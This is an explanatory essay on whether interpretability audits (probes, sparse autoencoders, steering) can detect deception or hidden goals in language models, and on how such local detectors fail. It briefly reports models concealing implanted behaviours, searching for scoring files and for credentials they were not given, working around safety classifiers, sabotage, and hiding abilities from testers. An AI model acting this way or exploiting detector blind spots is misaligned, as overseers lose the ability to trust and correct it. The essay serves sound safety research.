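# Can a safety audit find deception or a hidden goal in one part of a network, if a feature's identity depends on the rest?

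## What internal audits look for, and what makes a feature relational

A safety audit of a language model is an investigation into whether the model has dangerous tendencies that its developer did not intend. Auditors usually do this before release, mostly by giving the model tasks and reading what it writes. Some also look inside the model. A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation, and its developer can record every intermediate number. If some of those numbers reliably indicated that a model was deceiving its user or had a hidden goal, an auditor could check them directly instead of relying on what the model writes. A hidden goal is an aim that shapes the model's behaviour and that the model denies or does not disclose.

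Asking a model about its hidden behaviour is a poor way to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 language models for auditors to practise on, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. At first, many of these models confessed when asked. The researchers thought this unrealistic because a more capable model might conceal its flaws. So they trained the models further, until the models rarely confessed.

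Reading a model's output may also become less informative over time, because more of a capable model's reasoning can take place without appearing in its text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team now works on inspecting models' internal states during training and deployment. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

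Whether an audit can find deception by looking inside a network depends on what makes a pattern of numbers a sign of deception rather than something else. The answer may be the pattern itself, or what the rest of the network does with it. In the second case, the same numbers could mean different things on different occasions.

### Activations, and the tools that read them

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. People can't read activations by eye, so *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates them into English. Anthropic used this tool in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before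 release.

Most tools rest on a simpler idea, the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

Here x is the text and h(x) is the activation. Each ρ(x) measures how strongly the text has some property, such as being in French, and each w is a fixed list of numbers, the same length as the activation. The list defines a direction, just as two numbers define an arrow on a sheet of paper. To read a property off an activation, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in w and adds the results. If w is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) scores 5 and (4, −3) scores 0.

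The most direct detector built on this idea is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. The auditor collects texts labelled honest or deceptive, runs the model on them, records the activations at one layer, and fits a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. Once trained, the probe needs activations from only that layer. The probes in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents that use software tools, read layer 27 of the model GLM-4.7-Flash.

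Probes can do well on the kind of data they were trained on. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive from non-deceptive arguments about factual questions. The probes were more than 90% accurate on their best models but no better than chance on the smallest. By repeatedly erasing the direction a probe found and fitting a new probe, the researchers counted 20 deception directions in one model and nearly 100 in others. There may therefore be no single deception direction, though it is unclear how many of these directions concern deception. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by the philosopher Harding that this erase-and-refit method cannot separate the property a researcher has in mind from other properties that happen to accompany it.

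Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder can be trained without labelled examples of what the auditor is looking for. It is a separate, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary entries come without names, so researchers label each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic's account of the model's safety tests, describes a search of this kind. Anthropic's researchers picked out entries that matched concepts such as deception and reward hacking (cheating on the way a task is scored), then flagged training transcripts on which an entry's peak activity reached the top one percent of a reference set. In one flagged transcript, an entry labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for files about how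 its work would be scored.

Both tools show what an outsider can read from an activation, but not whether the network uses that information. Shi and colleagues separate these two questions on a scale of six claims about features. Low on the scale is the claim that some decoder can recover a property from the activation, which a good probe supports. Higher up is the claim that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour by the supposed route. Supporting that claim requires an intervention such as steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. One of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues gave their automated auditor steers with an honesty direction. They computed it from the difference between layer-40 activations on honest and dishonest answers, and the auditor sees the steered reply next to the ordinary one.

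Even the reading is less clean than the arithmetic above suggests. Researchers think networks represent more features than an activation has numbers, in which case some directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1. If the second is also active at strength 1, the reading drops to 0.5, although the first feature hasn't changed. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as when none is. This overlap alone can make a detector go wrong. The worry about relational features is separate and would remain even if every reading were perfect.

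The labels also need care. As Williams and colleagues explain, philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and lying as asserting what one does not believe. Someone can deceive without lying, through silence or a feint. Actors and novelists produce falsehoods without lying, and so do people who are mistaken. Both definitions require mental states, and whether language models have intentions or beliefs is controversial. A more tractable target for a detector is the knowing falsehood, a statement that a model makes while believing it false. Even this requires a minimal notion of belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Williams and colleagues discuss, argue that a state carrying the right information is a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour.

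### Trusting a model and catching it in the act

Auditing and monitoring can use the same probe, but for different purposes. An audit is meant to establish whether people should trust a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's audits can do this. They asked a human auditor to determine which of five models were saboteurs, having trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor used about 2,100 test transcripts generated by an automated agent and classified all five models correctly within two hours. This audit relied on behaviour alone, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

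Monitoring is meant to detect whether a model is misbehaving now. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes both a pre-release audit and monitoring of the model's use inside the company. The monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered.

Monitoring and auditing require different things of a signal. A monitor's alarm concerns one transcript, which a person can check. An auditor has to infer that a model will behave well in untested situations because a detector did not fire on the test cases. That inference is sound only if the signal means the same thing in those situations.

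### The pattern and what it stands for

The word "feature" can refer to a part of a network or to what that part represents, which blurs the question of what it takes for a signal to mean something. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples from well-known papers on image classifiers. One paper uses "feature" both for parts of the network that weights connect to one another and for things in the pictures, such as the heads of dogs. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the pattern inside a system that does the representing, from the content, which is what that pattern stands for. On a map, the ink lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a language model, the vehicle might be a direction at layer 27, and the content might be "this statement is false".

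A probe finds a vehicle, but calling it a deception probe makes a claim about the vehicle's content, and that claim needs justification. Training a probe only finds a correlation, which is not enough. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains why, using a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In the puzzle, a brain state occurs when its owner sees a dog, and occasionally when the owner sees a horse in bad light. Intuitively, the state means "dog", and it occurs by mistake when the owner sees the horse. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in bad light", and on that reading there was no mistake.

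Nearly the same puzzle arises in audits. A direction might be active both when a model lies to a user and when it writes dialogue for a lying character. It could be a deception signal that misfires on fiction, or an accurate signal for deception, whether real or depicted. The correlations fit both descriptions. Anthropic faced this problem in practice when it searched training transcripts. An automated step sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction. The pipeline had to use the surrounding text to do this, because the level of activity could not show why the feature was active.

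One family of theories answers Fodor by tying content to function, so that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In the classical versions these functions come from evolution, which would leave language models with no contents at all. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that a system can also acquire them by learning. Landau and Keren infer from this that content depends partly on the later parts of the system that use a state, so nobody, including an auditor, can settle what a state means by studying only what causes it.

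### Intrinsic and relational features

To individuate something is to say what makes it that particular thing. On an intrinsic view of features, the pattern alone determines which feature it is, so the same direction at the same layer is the same feature wherever it occurs. On the view called relational individuation, a feature's identity depends on its relations to the rest of the computation, meaning the inputs that produce it and the later steps that use it. Money is similar, in that two slips with identical paper and ink can differ in whether they are banknotes.

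A reader's comment on *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* contrasts finding features through their local statistics with finding them through their impact on the entire computation. The two methods won't necessarily find the same features.

"Features are relational" can mean several things, some far more worrying for an auditor than others. The mildest, which is hard to dispute, is that a feature's role differs between networks. Rotating all the activations at some layer, and undoing the rotation in the weights that read them, leaves the model's outputs exactly the same but changes the coordinates of almost every direction. An auditor can handle this by fitting a new probe for each model.

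A stronger claim is that a feature's role changes when developers retrain one network. Anthropic found signs of this in Claude Mythos Preview, where the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Its researchers therefore could not explain a change in behaviour just by noting that some feature had become more or less active. If deception features change in this way, a probe becomes unreliable and the auditor has to test it again after each update, which requires labelled data. But the developer at least knows when the weights have changed.

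A local detector judges a model from a small part of its internal state and applies the same rule in every context. The most direct challenge to this method is the claim that a feature's role changes between contexts within one fixed network. If the meaning of that small part varies with context, the rule will be wrong in some contexts, and because the network hasn't changed, the auditor has no retraining date to prompt a new check.

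Anthropic has an example that comes close. In one transcript, Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it hadn't been given, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. When researchers amplified the feature, the model searched much less, often because it stopped and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification of features like this one increased the misbehaviour. So amplifying a single direction can make a bad action more or less likely. This evidence is weaker than it may look, because steering can force activations to levels they might never reach on their own. The feature may also well have represented "this is risky" throughout, with only its effect on the next action varying. That would be more of a problem for a detector meant to predict what the model does next than for one meant to detect risky code, which would be unaffected.

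A part with fixed weights can still have a shifting role, as neurons show. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Whenever it is active, it adds the same list of numbers, scaled up or down, to the running total that passes from layer to layer, so its contribution keeps the same direction. The context determines when and how strongly the neuron contributes, and later layers determine what effect that has.

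### Three small networks

In a toy numerical example, an early part of a network, the encoder, computes a value s that is either 0 or 1, and a probe reads s without error. Later layers turn s into L, the log-odds that the model's next statement is false. If p is the probability that it is false, then L = ln(p/(1 − p)), so p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of about 0.88, and log-odds of −2 to about 0.12.

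In network A, L = 4s − 2. Network B has exactly the same encoder, but there L = 2 − 4s. In network C, L = (1 − 2g)(4s − 2), where g is a second feature, also 0 or 1, such as "I am acting in a play". The chances of a false statement are then:

| s | g | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
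| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In A, a probe for s is all the auditor needs. In B, the vehicle is numerically identical and the same texts produce it, but the reading predicts the opposite behaviour. An auditor who used the probe from A on B without refitting it would be wrong 88 times in 100. The same is true if B is simply A after some retraining. People who think that inputs determine content will say that s has the same content in both networks and B just uses it differently, while those who think that use determines content will say that these are two features. The auditor doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the table, which is enough to show that the probe needs refitting.

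C is worse. It behaves exactly like A as long as g = 0, so an auditor whose labelled examples include no plays will measure the same accuracy as in A and have no reason to suspect a problem. More examples without plays will not help. The detector has to read g as well as s, and a weighted sum of the two is not enough, because g reverses the effect of s and adding g can only shift the result. The detector needs the product of s and g, or a reading from a later layer where the network has already combined them.

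How well a probe for s alone detects falsehood in C depends on how often g = 1. If g = 1 in one case out of twenty, regardless of s, then a statement still has a 0.84 chance of being false when the probe reads s = 1. If g = 1 half the time, the chance is 0.5, and s alone carries no information about falsehood even though it helps determine every case.

People disagree about what an auditor should do if real models resemble C. One view is that searching for a local signal may be hopeless. If a state gets its meaning from its role in the whole system, or if a model can be deceptive without explicitly representing the deception anywhere, there may be no deception feature to find. Defenders of approximate locality reply that a signal is good enough for practical monitoring if it means nearly the same thing in nearly all the contexts a model meets. Others would audit the whole network, tracing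 how s and g combine to produce the statement. Behavioural auditors would judge the model by what it says and does under varied prompts and tasks, without examining s or g.

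## The argument that there may be no deception feature to find

Much of the case against searching for a local deception feature comes from *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), a personal essay by Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Smith thinks many researchers assume, without stating it, that anyone who had found and labelled all of a model's features would know everything the model was doing. If they were right, an auditor could look up "deception" in the list of features and check whether that feature was ever active. Smith objects to this assumption, but he does not deny that networks contain features, and he was working on sparse autoencoders when he wrote the essay.

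### A direction for every concept

Smith distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. He thinks the evidence for the weak version is good, and others agree. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls the hypothesis "remarkably useful" for understanding language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list studies that use linear methods to read variables off networks in tasks such as arithmetic, recalling facts and judging whether statements are true. They know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored non-linearly.

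This doesn't show that every feature is a direction. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the studies assume that linear methods will find the relevant variables if they exist, so the studies could easily miss variables that need other methods. Some features also seem to need several dimensions at once, which Smith counts as evidence against the view that every feature is a single direction.

Smith also questions a second assumption, monosemanticity, which is roughly that each direction has one meaning and that a person can work it out by studying that direction alone. If this and the strong hypothesis were both true, a long enough list of labelled directions would describe the whole model. Auditors could then check each entry for danger, a strategy called enumerative safety.

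A longer dictionary isn't necessarily closer to the features the network uses. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with six directions, three for colours and three for shapes. A sparse autoencoder with room for more entries might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". With enough room, it could learn a separate entry for every piece of training data, which would explain nothing. Similarly, a dictionary might have one entry for lying to customers about refunds and another for lying to testers about files, but none for deception in general.

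### Meaning as use

Even a direction that does a clear job may make no sense on its own. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a variable that counts the repetitions. When the counter stands at 7, the 7 corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who recorded the counter would see a number rise and reset for no apparent reason, unless they had also read the code. Smith sees no reason why networks should lack variables like this. A network could store each of them as a direction, and then the strong hypothesis would be true and monosemanticity false. Dictionary entries are usually labelled from the texts that activate them most, and this method would give a counter a poor label or none.

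Smith's other example comes from his own study of how Pythia, a family of small language models, handles relative clauses. In a sentence such as "the keys that the man holds are old", the verb has to agree with "keys", not "man", so the network has to keep track of which noun is plural. Several sparse autoencoder features seemed to do this. But when Smith looked at the texts from the whole dataset that activated these features most, many of the features seemed to have a narrower role. Someone labelling the features from those texts would have recorded the narrower role and missed the grammatical one.

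Smith concludes from this, paraphrasing Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere. The example is suggestive, but it is an informal observation on small models, and Smith gives no counts. Each feature could also stand for noun number throughout and happen to be most active in a narrow set of cases. Smith does not report a feature whose role in one circuit conflicted with its role in another, the case that would mislead a detector most.

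The philosophical idea behind Smith's claim is functional role semantics, also called conceptual role semantics, which holds that the meaning of a representation is the part it plays in an agent's perception, thought and decisions. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) gives the example of the word "and". A symbol means "and", whatever its shape, if a thinker who accepts two sentences is ready to join them with it, and a thinker who accepts the joined sentence is ready to accept each half. A representation's role also includes the effects it would have had in other circumstances, so watching what it does on a few occasions may not reveal its meaning.

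The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in a 1987 paper, which appears in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, that a concept's role includes its relations to things in the world, past and future. If he is right, even a complete record of a network's internal workings might not settle what some of its internal states represent.

Block describes functional role semantics as more a framework than a theory, because its supporters disagree about which uses determine a state's meaning. If every use counts, a state's meaning depends on everything else in the system, a view called holism. If only a few central uses count, a feature could keep its meaning while its other effects varied considerably, so a detector used in an audit would have a stable target.

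Recent accounts of representation in neural networks also emphasize use. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for a state to represent a property: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the state must be capable of being wrong. They illustrate this with a small circuit that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One unit registers whether the first pair match, another does the same for the second pair, and a third compares the two results.

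Geiger and colleagues then describe a second circuit that always gives the same answers as the first. It too has a unit that registers whether the first pair match, but a different unit computes the answer directly from all four objects. A probe on the matching unit would be perfectly accurate in both circuits, even though the second circuit's answer doesn't depend on that unit. They think the second circuit still represents the match in some sense, but they do not locate this representation in any particular set of activation values.

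In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, without taking a position on whether all are necessary. An internal state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables reliable behaviour, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but someone who could only use it to soak up spilled milk could not exploit that information.

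Yetman's map example also shows that one can accept all this without saying that every change of use changes meaning. A traveller who always holds the map the wrong way round gets lost as reliably as other people find their way, but Yetman thinks it is obviously false that this traveller has no map. On this account, the content stays the same while the behaviour it supports reverses, as it did between the toy networks A and B.

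### From use to a verdict on deception

Applied to audits, the claim about use leads to a short argument:

1. Whether an internal state is part of a deception depends on how the network produces it and what the network does with it.
2. A local detector reads the numbers at one place. It does not read how the network produced them or what it will do with them.
3. Two states can therefore look the same to the detector although only one of them is part of a deception.
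4. So no reading from a local detector can guarantee that a model is deceiving someone, or that it isn't.

Suppose some direction stands for "the reader will believe this, and it is false". A model cheating a customer could use it to choose the most convincing lie, and a model tutoring a student could use it to spot a misconception and correct it. The direction and the reading along it could be the same in both cases.

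The steps follow from one another, and the second is true more or less by definition. The first is hard to deny for deception, because the same false sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a play. Yetman's map shows that one can accept the first step without accepting Smith's view of features in general.

But Step 3 is only the claim that two such states *can* look alike, and a detector fails in practice only if they often do. A vending machine that checks only the paper and ink of banknotes works well enough, because nearly all slips with the right paper and ink come from a central bank. The probe in toy network C also worked well as long as the interfering feature was rare. The argument from use applies equally whether such features are rare or common, so an auditor can't use it to learn which is true of a real model. A deployed network's weights also stay the same from one text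 to the next, which is some reason to expect stability.

If the lack of a guarantee were enough to reject a method, the argument would also rule out reading transcripts. Nobody can tell from a single sentence in a transcript whether the writer was lying, because that depends on what the writer believed and intended, but reading transcripts is still useful.

The argument is a serious problem for an audit that finds no deception. Smith distinguishes between using features to find examples of worrying behaviour, for which he thinks they may be useful, and using them to give exhaustive guarantees. If a feature leads an auditor to a transcript in which the model plans to mislead someone, it doesn't matter much that the same feature means something else elsewhere. But for an auditor to conclude that a model is safe because no deception feature was active, every deception would have to involve some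 feature on the auditor's list, and the auditor would have to understand what that feature meant each time.

In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong. He now thinks the version that includes monosemanticity probably always failed because it leads to an infinite regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something has to understand the feature, and adding another feature only repeats the problem. At some point the network must use its features in a way that no further feature represents. He also noted that the strong hypothesis had become much less influential, and that researchers still valued sparse autoencoders as a tool for exploring and debugging models. His essay is therefore a weaker objection to current interpretability research than to researchers' hopes in 2024.

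### Deception as a description of the whole model

A second argument would apply even if every direction had a single, permanent meaning, because deception may not be the kind of thing a direction can represent. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Eleni Angelou and Lewis Smith (2025) begin by distinguishing algorithmic descriptions of a system, which give the steps by which it computes its output, from intentional descriptions, which attribute beliefs, desires and aims to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the second approach the intentional stance, and defends it by arguing that it often lets us predict what a system will do, whatever the system is like inside.

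Interpretability tools produce algorithmic descriptions, but Angelou and Smith are worried about strategic deception, which is described in intentional terms. In a comment elsewhere, Smith says that a model strategically deceives someone when it tries to make them believe something while believing the opposite. A model trained to say in every situation that the sky is green would not meet this standard, since what it says doesn't depend on its beliefs or anyone else's. A detector built from an understanding of the network would have to translate from one kind of description to the other, and Angelou and Smith think researchers have mostly taken for granted that they can do this.

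The translation is easy if one internal variable matches the intentional state, which Angelou and Smith call a simple correspondence. But deception could also be made up of simpler states in the network. They suggest that strategic deception needs models of the world, oneself and the user, goals that last over time, and a way to hide reasoning. An auditor might be able to find a part of the network for each of these but none for deception itself. An honest model could have most of these parts too, so a detector would have to recognise the combination.

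The network might also do the same job in several ways. For example, it could store one fact through three slightly different mechanisms and use a different one depending on how the user phrases a question. A probe trained on one mechanism would then miss the other two.

An auditor's hardest case is a network in which no part, and no manageable list of parts, corresponds to the deception. Angelou and Smith compare this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid, although no rule defines them. A person can describe gliders and predict their paths, but will not find one by examining the rule for a single cell.

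Dennett uses the term "tacit representation" for what a system knows or aims at without spelling it out anywhere. A spreadsheet cell represents a figure explicitly, but a chess player may know how knights move without having the rule written down anywhere in the mind, because a collection of habits and shortcuts produces the right moves. Dennett argues that this must sometimes happen, using a form of the regress argument that Smith later used. If a player decides on a move by consulting a mental picture of the board, the player still has to decide what to do on that board, and this can't go on forever.

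Smith's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, choosing move A over move B. The program represents some facts about the position explicitly, and researchers can read these off its network. But if it chooses A because it searched many moves ahead and the positions following A turned out better on average, there may be no place in the program that represents why A is better. A variable stores the chosen move, but an observer can already see that move on the board.

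Goals can be tacit too. Dennett's example is another chess program, which a competing program's designer criticized for thinking it should get its queen out early. This description was useful, because an opponent who believed it could plan to chase the queen around the board. But no part of the program explicitly represented that goal. Smith makes the same point about bacteria, which are good at pursuing the goal of leaving descendants but don't represent it. If a language model had a hidden goal of this kind, an auditor could search every activation for it and find nothing.

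The strength of this argument depends on whether strategic deception could be tacit. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and he uses AlphaZero only to show that tacit computation is possible. A habit like bringing out the queen needs little information about the opponent, but a strategic deceiver needs information about what its target believes and whether anyone is checking, so that it can adjust to both. The model may well represent that information explicitly even if the deception itself is tacit. Angelou and Smith recommend looking for these explicit representations, and they admit that they don't know what their research programme should be if this information is tacit too.

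They also raise the possibility that looking for deception inside a network is a category mistake, borrowing an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the University is. The visitor has missed nothing, since the University is the way those buildings and people are organised. Likewise, an auditor who asks which component is the deception may already have seen everything there is to see. A reader of their post objected that this goes too far, because in the worst case one can always point to the whole network, and any narrowing from there is progress. Smith replied that if the deception belongs to the network as a whole, it is still a mistake to expect a part that implements it.

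### Whether networks have separate beliefs

Philosophers had a similar dispute about much smaller networks. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon (1990) argued that common sense treats beliefs as separate items, "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in what people do (quoted in Frances Egan, *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*). A woman may believe both that a shop is cheap and that it is close, and go there only because it is close. This requires the two beliefs to be distinct enough for one to cause her trip without the other.

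Ramsey, Stich and Garon considered a type of connectionist network (an early form of neural network) that stores many propositions in the same connections. Nobody can point to the part that holds one proposition, or say which proposition led to a given answer. As Stich later summarised it, they concluded that certain models of this type are incompatible with the common-sense conception of belief, so if human memory worked like these models, people would not have beliefs in that sense.

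Their subject was the human mind, but the argument also applies to lie detection. A detector for knowing falsehoods compares a model's statements with its beliefs, so it needs beliefs that can be read. Such a detector seems more likely to work on large language models than on the networks of 1990. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear structure for recalled facts and for the truth of statements, which suggests that some belief-like states are separate enough for a researcher to read and change.

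A reader of Angelou and Smith's post proposed that if a model's belief in a fact corresponds to a single variable, an auditor could catch every case in which the model believes a fact and writes the opposite. The reader suggested that strategic deception is a kind of intentional lying, so an auditor who found no lying could be confident there was no strategic deception.

Smith thought this was the right sort of plan but doubted its first step. A network might store "Paris is in France" in one identifiable place but have no single variable for "this safeguard is adequate" or "there are no security flaws in this program", which are closer to what auditors care about. The auditor would also have to know which stored fact to compare with each statement. And a model could give whatever answer it predicted the user wanted to hear, without checking whether it was true, so there would be no contrary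 belief to find. The plan might catch many lies, but finding none would not show that the model was honest, because a model can deceive without lying.

Smith also conceded that he and Angelou had perhaps been overconfident, and that they had mainly been thinking of detectors built from an understanding of the network's mechanisms. A probe trained on labelled examples might not need a general theory of how beliefs relate to activations. But someone still has to label the examples, and labelling a statement as a lie requires a judgement about what the model believed.

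### Having the concept of deception

A model that can summarise a spy novel or warn a user about a fraudulent email needs some concept of deception. An auditor who finds a deception feature has therefore found something that an honest model would probably have too.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, as its main example of a concept inside a language model. The feature was active when the model received a picture of the bridge or text that mentioned it, in several languages. To test the feature's causal role, Anthropic fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. The model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge when asked about its physical form. Beckmann and Queloz, who draw on functional role semantics, take this as good evidence that the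 feature represents the bridge. A deception feature could pass the same tests and show only that the model can represent deception, not that it is deceiving anyone.

Block distinguishes what a human thought is about from whether it is a belief, a desire or something else, and this distinction explains the gap. The thought that someone is misleading the user could be a suspicion about a third party, a detail in a story or the model's own plan. All of these involve the concept of deception, so a detector for that concept could respond to any of them. To pick out the plan, an auditor has to know how the thought affects what the model does next.

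The reverse error is also possible. A model could in principle deceive a user while its deception feature stayed inactive, just as a person can lie without thinking "I am deceiving this person".

### The refusal direction

The best reply to Angelou and Smith is that simple correspondences do exist. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing one direction from the activations of chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These interventions show that the network uses the direction, as accounts based on functional role require. Angelou and Smith accept the example. "The model has decided to refuse" is an intentional description, and an auditor can replace it with a reading of one variable. So the fact that deception is an intentional notion does not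 by itself rule out a deception direction.

But refusal may be an unusually easy case. Developers train chat models to refuse many kinds of requests in much the same way, and a single switch is an efficient way for a network to do that. Deceptions have less in common, since they can involve false statements, misleading true ones or omissions. Refusals are also easy to recognise, so researchers can collect examples, find a direction and check the result by reading the model's replies. Deception is harder to recognise because a successful deception looks like an honest answer.

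Smith's remark about chess also applies here. He notes that a variable like the refusal direction represents a decision, not the reasons for it. An auditor studying refusal wants to know the decision, but the reasons matter more when the concern is deception. A model that says it can't help with a task may be following its safety training or hiding an ability from its testers, and a direction that controlled refusal could be equally active in both cases. Still, Smith later acknowledged that he should perhaps have given more weight to the possibility that deception does have a simple correspondence, even though he thought it unlikely in advance.

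## The argument that approximate locality is enough for monitoring

Arditi and colleagues could switch refusals on and off with one direction, without a full account of how the rest of the network uses it. Defenders of local detectors think most useful detection will likewise work without such an account. They can accept that a pattern is a deception feature only because of its role in the network, and still hold that an auditor can recognise the feature by the pattern alone, as long as the rest of the network behaves much the same way from one text to the next.

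### A key and its lock

Being the key to a certain door is a relational property, because it depends on the lock as well as the piece of metal. If the owner changed the lock, the same piece of metal would no longer be the key to that door. But a locksmith who knows which lock is on the door can pick the right key out of a pile by its shape, without trying any of them.

In a deployed language model, the weights correspond to the lock. They stay the same while the model is in use, so the later layers apply the same calculation to every activation. In the toy network A, the weights include the rule L = 4s − 2. This rule determines what s signifies, and a different rule, as in network B, would reverse it. A probe for A doesn't need access to the rule, because its threshold was fitted to labels that came from A's own behaviour, which depends on the rule.

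This answers the worry that features differ between models well, since after retraining the probe only has to be checked and refitted. It answers the worry about context less well. Fixed weights guarantee that the same complete set of activations leads to the same next-token predictions, but a local detector reads only a few of those activations, and the others vary with the text. Network C has fixed weights too, yet g reverses what s predicts. A detector can still identify a feature from local activations without revealing what effect the feature will have.

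How much this matters depends on how strongly the other activations interfere with the one the detector reads, and how often they do.

### Systems whose parts nearly stand alone

Scientists often study one part of a complex system while ignoring the rest, and this usually works. Herbert Simon tried to explain why in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system "nearly decomposable" if its subsystems affect one another weakly but not negligibly.

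Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to track how the building's temperature changes.

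Heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j at a rate r_ij for each degree of difference between them. In a table of these rates, with the cubicles listed room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and all the other numbers are zero or small. In any system with a table like this, each subsystem's short-run behaviour is approximately independent of the others'. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, as a room's temperature depends on the general warmth of the building.

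Someone who relies on a probe treats the network like this building and the probe like the one thermometer in a room. Suppose g only added 0.2 to the log-odds of a false statement, instead of reversing the effect of s as it does in network C. Acting in a play would raise the chance of a false statement from 0.88 to 0.90 when s = 1, and from 0.12 to 0.14 when s = 0, so a probe that ignored g would lose very little accuracy.

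Simon admitted that vanishingly few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought they were common in nature and explained why with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. If the phone rings while Tempus is working, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, so he loses little when he is interrupted. Simon calculated that if there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. Evolution likewise produces complex things much faster from stable parts, so most of the complex things we find are built that way.

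The parable may not apply to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, a little at a time, and a half-trained network doesn't lose its progress when training pauses. Hora's advantage therefore doesn't explain why training would produce separable parts, though there may be other reasons it would.

Simon also described some awkward cases that have counterparts in language models. He noted that consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of an economy, so economists can't treat it as a nearly separate part. Similarly, every layer of a language model reads from and adds to the same running total. He also noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances. In a language model, a mechanism called attention lets a word directly affect how the model processes another word thousands of tokens later. Two activations can therefore be far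 apart in the text and still depend heavily on each other.

*Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's later work, identifies non-linear causation as another problem for near-decomposability. Network C, which multiplies s by g, is a small example. Researchers would therefore have to measure whether a given network is nearly decomposable, since Simon's paper only makes it reasonable to hope so.

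### How wrong a local reading can be

A detector can also survive strong interference if the interference is rare. A short calculation covers both cases.

Let s be the signal that the detector reads, and let c be the context, meaning everything else that affects whether the model is deceiving someone. P(s, c) is the true chance of deception given both, and q(s) is the detector's estimate from s alone. Approximate locality holds if

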